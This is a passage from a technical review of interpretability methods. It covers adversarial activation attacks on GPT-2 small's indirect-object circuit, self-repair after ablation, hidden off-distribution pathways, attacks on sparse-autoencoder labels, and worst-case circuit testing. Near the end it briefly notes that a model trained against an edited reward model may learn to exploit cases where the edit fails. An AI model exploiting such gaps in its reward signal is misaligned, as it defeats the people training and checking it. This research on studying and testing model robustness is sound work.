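The following explanation of Cangi's layer pattern is an untested inference. If the experimenter adds the vector after the last block, only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain, and neither can move information between tokens. Ignoring normalisation, the vector therefore changes each name's logit by a fixed amount, whatever the prompt. The bias in GPT-2 small's final normalisation has the same kind of effect. According to the TransformerLens notebook, it raises "John" by 1 logit relative to "Mary" on every prompt.

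The notebook also contains two prompts in which Dan and Sid swap roles. The logit difference is 1.72 when Dan is the right answer and 5.28 when Sid is. If a shared vector raises Sid's logit by c relative to Dan's, these become

1.72 − c and 5.28 + c

A shift of 2 makes the model choose Sid when Dan is right, but makes it more confident when Sid is right. The two differences always add up to 7, so they cannot both be negative. If the names in every pair take each role equally often, and the model initially answers both prompts correctly, a shared vector can flip at most half of the answers. Normalisation rescales each difference without changing its sign, although its bias slightly complicates this.

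This limit would still allow accuracy to fall to 50%, but Cangi saw almost no change. The training objective may explain why accuracy did not fall further. The average of the two differences stays at 3.5 for any c, so an optimiser minimising the average logit difference has almost no gradient. The argument also assumes lenient accuracy, which compares only the two names. A shared vector could still reduce strict accuracy to zero by promoting "the".

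A vector chosen separately for each prompt avoids this limit because it can point from the correct name's unembedding vector towards the wrong name's, which lowers the logit difference on every prompt.

Some related evidence suggests that vectors work differently at the last layer. Sinii and colleagues compared the average change that each of their mathematical-reasoning vectors caused in the final state of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The changes from earlier-layer vectors had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with each other, but only about 0.21 with the change from the last-layer vector.

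### What a shared vector can do earlier

The same vector, applied before the name movers run, can favour different names on different prompts because it can change where heads attend. The S-inhibition signal is an obvious target because it has the same form whatever the names are. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) replaced the output of S-inhibition head 8.10 with a vector along one direction extracted from the head's weights. By changing only the vector's size and sign, they could make name mover 9.9 avoid either the first or the second name.

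On 100 prompts in each name order, a setting that misdirected the name mover in one order helped it in the other. By Wang and colleagues' formula, forcing the position signal to one value would give a logit difference of about −1.3 in one order and 3.3 in the other, so accuracy across both orders would fall to about half.

Another mechanism must therefore explain near-zero accuracy on a balanced set of prompts. The vector may make the name movers attend to the second mention of the repeated name. That name is the wrong answer in every prompt, and the S-inhibition heads normally suppress attention to both of its mentions. The table compares this change with the two other kinds of shared change.

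| Order of the names | Right answer | Raise "John" over "Mary" | Avoid the first name | Attend to the second mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | Mary | harms | harms | harms |
| John, Mary, John | Mary | harms | helps | harms |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | helps | helps | harms |
| John, Mary, Mary | John | helps | harms | harms |

Balancing only the roles is not enough. A test set containing just the first and last rows would make each name the answer equally often, but a shared vector could still make the model fail on every prompt by suppressing attention to whichever name comes first. Cangi does not say how the prompts were balanced, so an unbalanced set could have caused the collapse in layers 0 to 7.

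The effect of a perturbation also depends on which token it is added to. Merullo and colleagues could change which name the name mover avoided by adding a signal from a duplicate-token head at one of the first two names. If a shared vector is always added at the indirect object's token, its placement depends on which name is correct, so it could mark that name as a repeat whichever name comes first.

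The gradual decline from layer 8 to layer 10 fits this account, because fewer heads remain to misdirect. By the start of layer 10, name movers 9.6 and 9.9 have copied a name, and only 10.0 and some of the backup heads have yet to run. In the patching experiments of *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the final token also becomes the main site of the prediction by layers 10 and 11, so a vector added to earlier tokens can affect the prediction less.

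### A test of the explanation

The simplest rival explanation is that Cangi's last-layer vector was too short, since the same budget produces a weaker attack in later layers. Comparing shared and per-prompt vectors at the same budget would distinguish the two explanations.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) already tests this circuit on pairs of prompts that exchange the two names. An experimenter could extend each pair to the four prompts in the table, add vectors at the final "to" immediately after the last block, and count an answer as right if the correct name outranks the other one. The argument predicts three results:

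- A shared vector trained on all four prompts leaves accuracy at 50% or higher.
- Per-prompt vectors of the same length reduce accuracy to almost zero.
- A shared vector trained and tested only on prompts where the answer is "Mary" also reduces accuracy to almost zero.

If the per-prompt vectors fail too, the budget is probably too small and the attack should be repeated with longer vectors. If the shared vector pushes accuracy on all four prompts far below 50%, the most likely cause is a mistake in the code or in the balance of the prompts, because the arithmetic makes that result almost impossible.

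The experimenter should then repeat the comparison before layer 7, before the S-inhibition heads run. Accuracy of about 50%, with all the failures in one name order, would suggest that the vector had held the position signal constant. Accuracy near zero would suggest a mechanism that follows the names' roles, and the name movers' attention patterns would show whether these heads had shifted their attention to the second mention.

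### What a full replication would record

Even clean accuracy depends on the set-up. GPT-2 small chose the right name on 99.3% of the prompts used by Wang and colleagues and about 97% of Cangi's, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% on its version of the task. A replication would need to publish at least the following.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Templates, names, and results for each of the four prompt types | shows whether the vector depends on particular names or on their order |
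| The scoring rule and the logits of both names | separates choosing the wrong name from predicting some other word |
| The exact layer, the tokens, and whether the vector goes in before or after the block | determines which heads can still respond |
| The vector's length and the length of the unnormalised activations at the same point | makes budgets comparable across layers |
| The objective, number of steps and random seeds, with separate training and test prompts | shows whether a weak result comes from the search |
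| Results for control vectors of the same length | shows whether the direction matters |
| Position and name signals in each S-inhibition head's output | shows what the vector changed |
| Perplexity on ordinary text under the attack vector | shows how much general damage it does |

Both signals need to be measured in each S-inhibition head because earlier results differ on which heads carry which signal. Mueller and colleagues matched the position signal to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the name signal to 8.10, but Merullo and colleagues controlled the position signal through 8.10 alone. Head 8.10 may carry both signals, so a vector aimed at one could disturb the other.

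## Checking that the damage belongs to the circuit

An experimenter can measure a perturbation's damage correctly, with matched controls, and still draw the wrong conclusion about the circuit. Later parts of the model may compensate for a damaged attention head, which makes the head look less important than it is. The perturbation may also work through a pathway that the model never uses on real text, or it may mainly disrupt the tool that labels the activations and hardly change the model itself.

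### How later layers hide damage

When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers in GPT-2 small, backup name movers made up for much of the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

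"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" compared each layer's direct effect, what its output adds to the top token's logit, with the fall in that logit after the layer was ablated. The fall should be at least as large as the direct effect, because later layers that rely on the ablated one should also contribute less. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, which the paper named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

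A simple model shows why such results are hard to interpret. Let a component write x, let u be the value it writes on the current input, and let the output be y = x + f, where f is the response of later layers. Ablation sets x to zero. It leaves y unchanged in both of these cases:

- Erasure: f is always −x, so the component's output never reaches the answer.
- Self-repair: f is 0 while the component works and u when it is missing.

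In the first case the component never affected the answer, and in the second it did until something replaced it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head loses a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the lost direct effect.

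Part of the effect comes from the final normalisation. If S and S′ are the sizes of the residual stream before and after ablation, and no other later component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so normalisation amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, and removing a head takes away its direct effect of 0.5. If normalisation then scales up the remaining 14.5 by 2%, the logit becomes 14.79. It has fallen by only 0.21, because the rescaling offset more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head matters most.

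The logit difference is less sensitive to this rescaling because it is usually much smaller than the logit itself. With a logit difference of 3.5, the same 2% adds back only 0.07. An adversarial perturbation can also exaggerate the damage, because normalisation shrinks every logit if the added vector lengthens the final residual stream.

Some MLP neurons contribute to self-repair by counteracting a head's effect when the head is present and doing so less when it is removed. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons in the last layer offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons did this on different prompts. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

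### Backups or standing opposition

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, looked for components that become important only after others fail. They ablated each head of GPT-2 small twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three name movers, and ranked heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the eight known backup heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

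Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held the backups at their clean outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had offset part of the loss. Normalisation does not explain the pattern, since fixing its scale at the clean values raised the ranking's score to 0.983.

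*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, from October 2026, interprets much of this differently. It argues that the later components already respond to the name movers in the clean model, and that ablation merely reveals this standing relationship. To test the idea, the study varies the name movers' signal gradually instead of deleting it. Let a be a component's activation on one prompt and a′ its activation on a partner prompt with the two names exchanged. The dose λ sets the activation to

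a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

The activation has its normal value at λ = 1 and the partner's value at λ = −1. At λ = 0 it is halfway between them and no longer distinguishes the two prompts.

Ordinary ablations also correspond to doses, but the experimenter does not choose the dose. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on one prompt and 1 on its partner. Setting it to zero gives λ = −1.67 on the first prompt, which more than reverses the signal, and λ = 1.67 on the partner, which strengthens it. Mean ablation is better centred, but for name mover 9.6 its λ still fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs.

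At each dose, the researchers measured a later component's contribution by swapping in its output from the partner prompt, where the core signal had the same dose, and recording the fall in the logit difference. They fitted a straight line:

contribution = c + γλ

A negative γ means the component contributes more as the original signal weakens. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged statements true or false. Of the 81 directions tested in these models, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

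The indirect-object experiment varied name-mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 together on 300 prompt pairs. Seven of the ten heads tested in layers 10 and 11 responded linearly, all with negative slopes.

| Head | Role according to Wang and colleagues | γ |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | backup name mover | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | backup name mover | −0.084 |
| 11.6 | not in their circuit | −0.058 |
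| 10.0 | name mover | −0.055 |
| 11.9 | backup name mover | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | −0.018 |

Going from λ = 1 to λ = 0 raises each head's contribution by the size of its γ. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, accounts for about 71% of the total increase, so most of the apparent repair in this experiment comes from that head no longer suppressing the answer. Backup heads 10.1 and 10.6 did not respond measurably. The other negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response, which became almost straight when the researchers also controlled 10.7.

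### Where the two readings differ

A backup that contributes more as the name movers weaken has a negative slope γ under either reading, so a negative slope alone cannot distinguish the two. The shape of the response is more informative. A standing response should change in proportion to the dose, even when the signal weakens only slightly, whereas a dormant backup should stay near its resting level until most of the signal has gone, and then rise.

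On the indirect-object task, lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at ½ and −½ well, with a median error of 0.23 standard errors. This is evidence against a sudden switch, but it does not rule out gradual recruitment, because a smooth curve would pass close to the same points. In the four larger models, a quadratic curve predicted the responses at the intermediate doses considerably better than the straight line did.

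The two studies also differ in the size of the backups' response. Adding the fitted slopes for the six backup heads in layers 10 and 11 gives a rise of about 0.26 at λ = 0, compared with the 1.11 that Gong and colleagues measured after removing the name movers. The studies disturbed different sets of name movers and measured contributions differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. The gap may also arise because the name movers still write an even mixture of both names at λ = 0, while removing them leaves neither name. A backup that responds to a missing name would then react only to the removal.

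Comparing how the backups respond to both changes, using the same name movers and the same measure, would test this explanation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* acknowledges that its general account would be less plausible if a component had almost no influence in the clean model but became active under ablation. The backups in GPT-2 small are not a clear example, because they already contribute 0.57 before the name movers fail.

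Both mechanisms may operate in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. Heads that suppress copied tokens gradually stopped suppressing them, while a separate group of backup heads contributed more. The researchers then left the retrieval heads running but removed their output from the inputs of selected later heads. The suppressing heads again suppressed less, but the backup heads did not contribute more, so the backup heads must have been responding to something other than the loss of that direct input.

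### Checking for compensation after an attack

Under either reading, an attack can damage a head more than the final answer shows, in which case the head's direct contribution falls by much more than the logit difference. The experimenter can repeat the attack while holding later heads and MLPs at their clean outputs. If the logit difference falls further, those components were compensating for the damage, whereas a recovery means they were passing it on. Repeating the attack with the normalisation scale fixed at its clean value isolates the part of the effect due to normalisation.

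The dose scale can also show how far an attack has pushed a head. If o is the head's clean output, o_δ its output under attack and o′ its output on the partner prompt, then

λ = 1 − 2 (o_δ − o)·(o′ − o) / ‖o′ − o‖²

An attack that fully reverses both name movers gives each a λ of −1. By the fitted line, this would raise the contribution of head 10.7 by about 1.8, twice the rise at λ = 0. Two attacks that cause the same loss in the final answer may therefore have damaged the name movers by quite different amounts.

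### Pathways that real inputs never use

An optimiser searches for any vector that changes the answer, including one that works through parts of the model that are inactive on real inputs. Makelov and colleagues found such a case in the layer-8 MLP of GPT-2 small. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) analyses when such off-distribution activations make an explanation wrong.

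Some changes that make an activation unlike any real one are harmless. If a change v to an activation h lies in a direction that the next weight matrix W maps to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, and nothing later changes. Harmful changes switch on a hidden pathway, and Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how.

The network receives four numbers and has three hidden units. Each unit outputs zero when its total is negative:

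- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs "A" if the sum of the three units is positive. The only real activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates unit 1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates unit 2. The real activations for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the units. Unit 3 is inactive on all four.

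A researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first class-B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Units 1 and 2 stay at zero, but unit 3 outputs 0.5, so the network answers "A". The intervention succeeds, but the researcher learns nothing from it about how the network normally recognises class A.

Such a change can also have an effect that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third answer, "C", and a context value that pushes towards it. After the same intervention, the network answered "A" when the context value was below 0.75 and "C" when it was above. Without the intervention, no context value below 1 would have produced "C". Testing the intervention in only one context could therefore miss the problem.

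### Remedies and how well they work

One remedy is to move the altered activation to the nearest mixture of real ones. In the toy network this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which leaves unit 3 inactive, and the answer is no longer "A". But a mixture of real activations can itself be unrealistic. This point is the average of the two class-A activations, yet the network does not classify it as class A.

Another remedy is to list the units active after the intervention but inactive on every real input. Grant and colleagues also add a penalty that pulls each altered activation towards the average of real activations with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the altered activations more realistic without reducing the intervention's success. They caution that the penalty lowers the risk of hidden pathways but cannot rule them out.

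Keeping the perturbation small is not enough either. Suppose an intervention copies one component of the difference between two real activations, as in the position-signal experiment of Makelov and colleagues. The change can never be larger than the full difference, but *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that it can still activate a dormant pathway.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested detection methods by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small and three models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' normal answers did not change. They switched a pathway off to see whether an intervention had depended on it. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that".

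Liu and Chen trained directions so that replacing an activation's component along them with the component from another prompt changes the model's answer. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successful changes relied mainly on those pathways, which were easier for the optimiser to use than the model's own mechanism.

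On the pronoun task, two common measures of how far an altered activation lies from real ones did worse than chance at detecting changes that used hidden pathways. This happened because those changes were often closer to real activations than the genuine changes were.

Liu and Chen got better results by checking activity downstream. They recorded the range of each later MLP neuron's activation on real prompts with the same answer, then repeated the intervention while keeping each of these neurons within its range. If much of the preference for the new answer disappeared, the intervention had relied on abnormal activity. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. It was much less reliable when the planted pathway used an unusual combination of neurons that each stayed within its normal range, with scores on the three larger models falling to between 0.39 and 0.70.

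In GPT-2, penalizing abnormal downstream activity during training also helped. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied on the visible planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

Planted pathways show what an optimiser can exploit, but not how common such pathways are. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. When Liu and Chen barred the search in Qwen2.5-7B from the most obvious directions, about 30% of its successes on a subject-verb agreement task relied heavily on such neurons. They call these cases candidates because they had no planted pathway to confirm the cause.

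These interventions aimed to produce a particular answer, not to do as much damage as possible. The test also examines only MLP neurons at the final position. To apply it to the indirect-object circuit, an experimenter would need to include attention heads and the other positions. If the attack makes the model answer "John", the normal ranges should come from real prompts where "John" is correct. If the model returns to "Mary" when its activity is kept within those ranges, that would suggest that the failure needed abnormal activity.

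### When an unnatural failure still matters

A failure that depends on a silent pathway is still a real property of the model. Grant and colleagues, like Liu and Chen, stress that the harm from off-distribution activity depends on the claim being made. Liu and Chen note that such activity may be acceptable evidence if the claim is only that a set of directions is sufficient to control behaviour.

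Whether a silent pathway matters for robustness depends on what an attacker can access. If an attacker can edit activations, or if several models exchange activations instead of text, the pathway is a weakness even if ordinary prompts never use it. If the attacker can only write prompts, the experimenter must find a prompt that triggers the failure before calling it a practical risk. Neither result would show that the pathway belongs to the circuit that normally performs the task.

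### When the labels change more than the model

Researchers often attach a short description to each direction in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and use the active directions to summarise what a model represents. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested whether tiny changes to a prompt could alter this summary. They used Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B with four text datasets, and took 200 pairs of unrelated texts for each combination of model, SAE and dataset.

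Each attack replaced one token or added one at the end. The search used gradients to find promising tokens, then kept the one that changed the SAE directions most. The goal of some attacks was to make the active directions differ from the original ones, while the goal of others was to match those of an unrelated text. The main measure was the share of the most active directions that two texts had in common.

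A single token reduced the overlap with the original text to roughly 20–30%, or nearly doubled the overlap with an unrelated text. Attacks on selected individual directions also usually worked, and about 90% of attempts to switch one off succeeded. The search consistently failed to switch on the directions that were least active for the original text, probably because many of them never activate on any input.

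As a control, Li and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym. The overlap with the original fell to between 66% and 73%, and none of the selected individual directions switched on or off. So the summaries change somewhat even after a harmless edit, but the attacks had a much larger effect.

To check whether the model had changed as well, the researchers trained simple classifiers on its activations to detect a broad property, such as whether a prompt was harmful or a film review was positive. After the attacks, the share of texts where the classifier missed the property rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. The models' short summaries also rarely mentioned the adversarial token.

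This is good evidence that the broad topic survived, but weaker evidence that the model's computation stayed the same, because the study did not compare next-token probabilities before and after the attack. A classifier for "harmful" could keep working even if many finer details changed.

Part of the instability may come from how an SAE selects its active directions. If a direction switches on above a threshold of 1, a drop in its strength from 1.02 to 0.98 removes its label, although the activation has barely changed. Comparing the directions' strengths as well as their labels would reveal such cases.

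The attacks changed text, but the same caution applies to vectors added to activations. An optimised vector could activate an SAE direction labelled "female names" without that direction causing the model's mistake. To check, the experimenter can start from the clean activation and add only the part of the change that the SAE assigns to that direction. If the model still does the task correctly, the label does not explain the failure. The labels can also stay the same while the answer changes, because an SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly.

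### A checklist

1. Compare the fall in each damaged head's direct contribution with the fall in the logit difference.
2. Repeat the attack with later components held at their clean outputs, then with only the normalisation scale fixed.
3. Record which later neurons and heads leave the range they have on real prompts with the same answer, and rerun the attack with them kept inside it.
4. Test the perturbation in several contexts, since a hidden change may affect only some of them.
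5. Check every SAE label against the logits, and test whether the labelled direction alone reproduces the damage.
6. State whether the result concerns how the model normally does the task or how it responds to someone who can edit its activations.

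## Testing a circuit in the worst case

Researchers can also test a proposed circuit by searching for the prompts, or the ways of ablating the rest of the model, for which the circuit disagrees most with the full model. Any disagreement is evidence against the claim that the circuit's few components reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. For small networks, researchers can prove that no large disagreement exists anywhere in a continuous region of inputs.

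### What an average can hide

Suppose the KL divergence between a model's output and its circuit's output is 0.1 on 990 prompts and 10 on another ten. The average is about 0.2, which looks like a good match even though the circuit fails completely on the ten prompts. When a model is almost certain of one token, the KL divergence is roughly −log p, where p is the probability the circuit gives that token. A divergence of 0.1 then means p is about 90%, and a divergence of 10 means it is about 0.005%. With the logit difference, even common failures can disappear from the average, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

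### Searching over prompts

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined the worst cases directly by comparing three published circuits with the models they came from. The first was the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. The second was the greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third was the docstring circuit, in a four-layer model without MLPs, which predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation.

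For each task, the researchers drew 1,000 clean prompts and 1,000 corrupted ones and tested all one million pairs. Connections inside the circuit carried values from the clean prompt, and all other connections carried values from the corrupted prompt. They measured the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's output. In the main experiment, any clean prompt could go with any corrupted one. In a second experiment, the two prompts differed only in the details relevant to the task, so a pair for the indirect-object task had the same place and object but different names.

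| KL divergence | Indirect object | Docstring | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair: mean | 5.15 | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| Any pair: 99th percentile | 9.25 | 8.03 | 4.23 |
| Any pair: maximum | 14.64 | 12.07 | 5.31 |
| Matched pairs: mean | 0.59 | 1.38 | 0.08 |
| Matched pairs: 99th percentile | 2.49 | 4.57 | 0.33 |
| Matched pairs: maximum | 8.83 | 9.97 | 0.60 |

The greater-than circuit did best. Its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases. The divergences were high because the corrupted values spread the probability over many more answers. Few two-digit endings give a year later than 1694, but almost any ending gives a year later than the 1601 in a corrupted prompt.

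The docstring failures mostly came from one corrupted prompt, which appeared in seven of the ten worst pairs. It describes a function with a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the clean prompt did not contain that word, so components outside the circuit must be able to carry parameter names to the output.

For the indirect-object circuit, the worst prompts often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model that are otherwise dormant, but they did not identify those parts. This can only be a partial explanation, since four of the ten worst cases were about a basketball. The prompts used only eight different objects, so prompts with other objects may be worse.

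In eight of those ten cases, the circuit's top prediction was "them". This is probably because the corrupted prompts name three different people. After "Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to", the natural next word is "them". The circuit is meant to explain how the model selects between two names, not why it predicts a name instead of a pronoun, so these failures are partly outside its scope.

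The matched pairs are stronger evidence against the circuit. In all ten of the worst cases listed, the circuit predicted the repeated name where the model predicted the right one. One prompt described Stephen and Jacob having fun at a house and ended "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model predicted "Stephen", while the circuit gave "Jacob" a logit of 20.96, more than 6 above any other token. The circuit therefore fails at its main task on some ordinary prompts, although its average divergence of 0.59 is much better.

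### How many prompts to test

A sample cannot show how bad the worst prompt is, but it can put a limit on a percentile. Draw n independent samples, sort them from smallest to largest, and take the value in position k = ⌈(p + ε)n⌉. Here p is the percentile of interest, written as a fraction, and ε is a safety margin. The probability that this value is at least as high as the true percentile is

P(B ≤ k − 1), where B follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability p

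For the 95th percentile, a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, n is 1,282. The experimenter sorts the values in ascending order and uses the 1,231st, which is the 52nd largest, as the estimate. On average, about 1,218 samples fall below the true 95th percentile, with a standard deviation of about 8. The estimate is too low only if at least 1,231 samples fall below the true percentile, which happens about 5% of the time.

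The million pairs reuse the same 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts, so they are not independent samples. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso conservatively treat them as 1,000 samples, which gives about 92% confidence for the 95th percentile with the same margin.

Random sampling is also inefficient for finding rare failures. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects a fraction q of prompts, an experimenter needs about 3/q samples, or 30,000 if the failure affects one prompt in 10,000. A search that uses gradients to choose names and objects could find such failures in fewer runs.

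### Changing the form of the prompt

All of these prompts come from the same few templates. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the indirect-object circuit on prompts on which it should fail. One version adds "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. Both names then occur twice, so discarding every repeated name leaves none to give as the answer. Another version mentions Mary three times.

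| Mentions of the right name | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit outperformed the full model because the ablation helped it. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". The test ablates all paths from tokens to the duplicate-token and induction heads, except those from the second "John". Head 8.6 then attends mainly to "John", and the name movers avoid that name, which is always the wrong answer. Nainani and colleagues point out that the full model does not solve the task this way.

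A search for new circuits on the altered prompts found all the original heads again. The new circuits shared 92% and 85% of their connections with the original, and the differences were extra connections from the added tokens. The original circuit therefore lacked connections needed for these prompts, but its heads were still relevant.

Circuits can differ even when the model works the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a word from earlier in the prompt, varying how common the words were. The circuits looked different, but those found with rare words worked on common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared across most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

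To check the method, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. In these models, the same procedure did find circuits that differed in function as well as structure.

They also found that a common shortcut in testing makes circuits look better than they are, raising accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in their experiments. The shortcut is to keep every outgoing connection of a selected component instead of only the connections in the circuit.

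A transfer test is informative only if the circuit works on the prompts used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports circuits for GPT-2 that contain 5% of the model's connections. One circuit, found on prompts with the names in ABBA order, had a faithfulness of −0.12 on that order and 0.20 on the reverse order. Because its faithfulness was so low on the original prompts, the change between orders is weak evidence of whether the mechanism transfers.

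### Searching over ablations

The usual test of a circuit removes everything outside it at once, which can miss components whose effects cancel. Suppose one outside component adds 3 to the logit difference and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit difference unchanged, but removing only the first lowers it by 3. A stricter test lets an adversary choose which supposedly unimportant components to remove and how much of each.

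*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses this test in a method called adversarial parameter decomposition. The method divides the model's weights instead of its heads. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

where part c reads the activation along the direction v_c and writes along u_c. A separate network estimates the importance g_c of each part at each token, from 0 to 1. The adversary then scales each part by a mask

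m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c, where r_c is between 0 and 1

If g_c is 1, the mask is always 1 and the adversary cannot touch the part. If g_c is 0, the adversary can remove the part, keep it or reduce it by any amount. With an importance of 0.2, it can reduce the part to 20% of its strength but no further. The adversary uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to choose the values r_c that maximise

KL(output with the original weights ‖ output with the masked weights)

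During training, the method adjusts the parts and their importance scores to keep this loss low even under the adversary's masks. Further penalties push it to minimize the number of parts it marks as important.

The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. On average, 205 of the roughly 10,000 parts in use were important at any one token. Randomly chosen masks raised the model's loss on ordinary text only from 2.71 to 2.84. Masks chosen by the adversary raised it far more, by an amount that depended heavily on how long the adversary searched.

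| PGD steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most log 50,277, or 10.8, from the original. After 160 steps, the masked model was therefore much worse than uniform guessing, which means it was confidently wrong. The divergence was still rising at 320 steps, so the true worst case is unknown. Stopping at 20 steps would have made the decomposition look fairly robust.

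### How much robustness to demand

A test that demands too little robustness would accept decompositions that explain nothing. The paper's example is a decomposition with a separate part for every prompt, each built to reproduce the model's output on that prompt alone. This lookup table passes perfectly if the test removes all the other parts at once, but it fails if the adversary can leave some of them in, because they interfere.

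Robustness also lets researchers combine explanations. If the parts S₁ explain the output on one prompt and the parts S₂ explain it on another, keeping both sets should give the right output on both prompts. This works only if keeping S₂ doesn't make the output on the first prompt wrong.

But requiring complete robustness would rule out good decompositions, because the adversary can exploit the noise from inactive parts. The paper acknowledges that it has no fully satisfying answer, but suggests requiring robustness only to the ablations researchers are likely to perform, on the inputs they care about.

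This standard is reasonable for someone who wants to remove a model's knowledge of biology, since parts chosen by topic are unlikely to be the worst combination an adversary could find. It is too weak if something will later search for failures. In an example from uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, researchers edit a reward model, which scores another model's behaviour during training. The other model may learn to exploit exactly the cases in which the edit fails, so an ablation that no researcher would choose could matter.

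It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from noise. The adversary has to use the same mask r_c for all 128 texts in a batch, which limits how much it can exploit noise in any one text. Suppose that 10,000 inactive parts each push a prediction up or down at random by an amount s. An adversary that targets one prediction can keep only the parts that push it down, lowering it by about 5,000s. If it has to keep the same parts for 128 unrelated predictions, it can lower them by at most about 350s on average, so sharing the mask reduces the problem about 14-fold but does not remove it.

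One could check this directly by applying the mask found on one batch to new texts. If the damage mostly disappeared, the adversary had fitted noise. If it remained, the decomposition would have a systematic fault. The researchers suspect that much greater robustness is achievable, so they do not attribute the whole collapse to an unfair test.

Another way to limit the adversary is to allow only activation values that occur on real inputs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that is supposed to exceed a threshold exactly when a token is a variable containing a string. Setting that neuron to any realistic value above the threshold should not affect performance. According to the paper, its circuits are not maximally faithful.

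### Proving agreement over a continuous region

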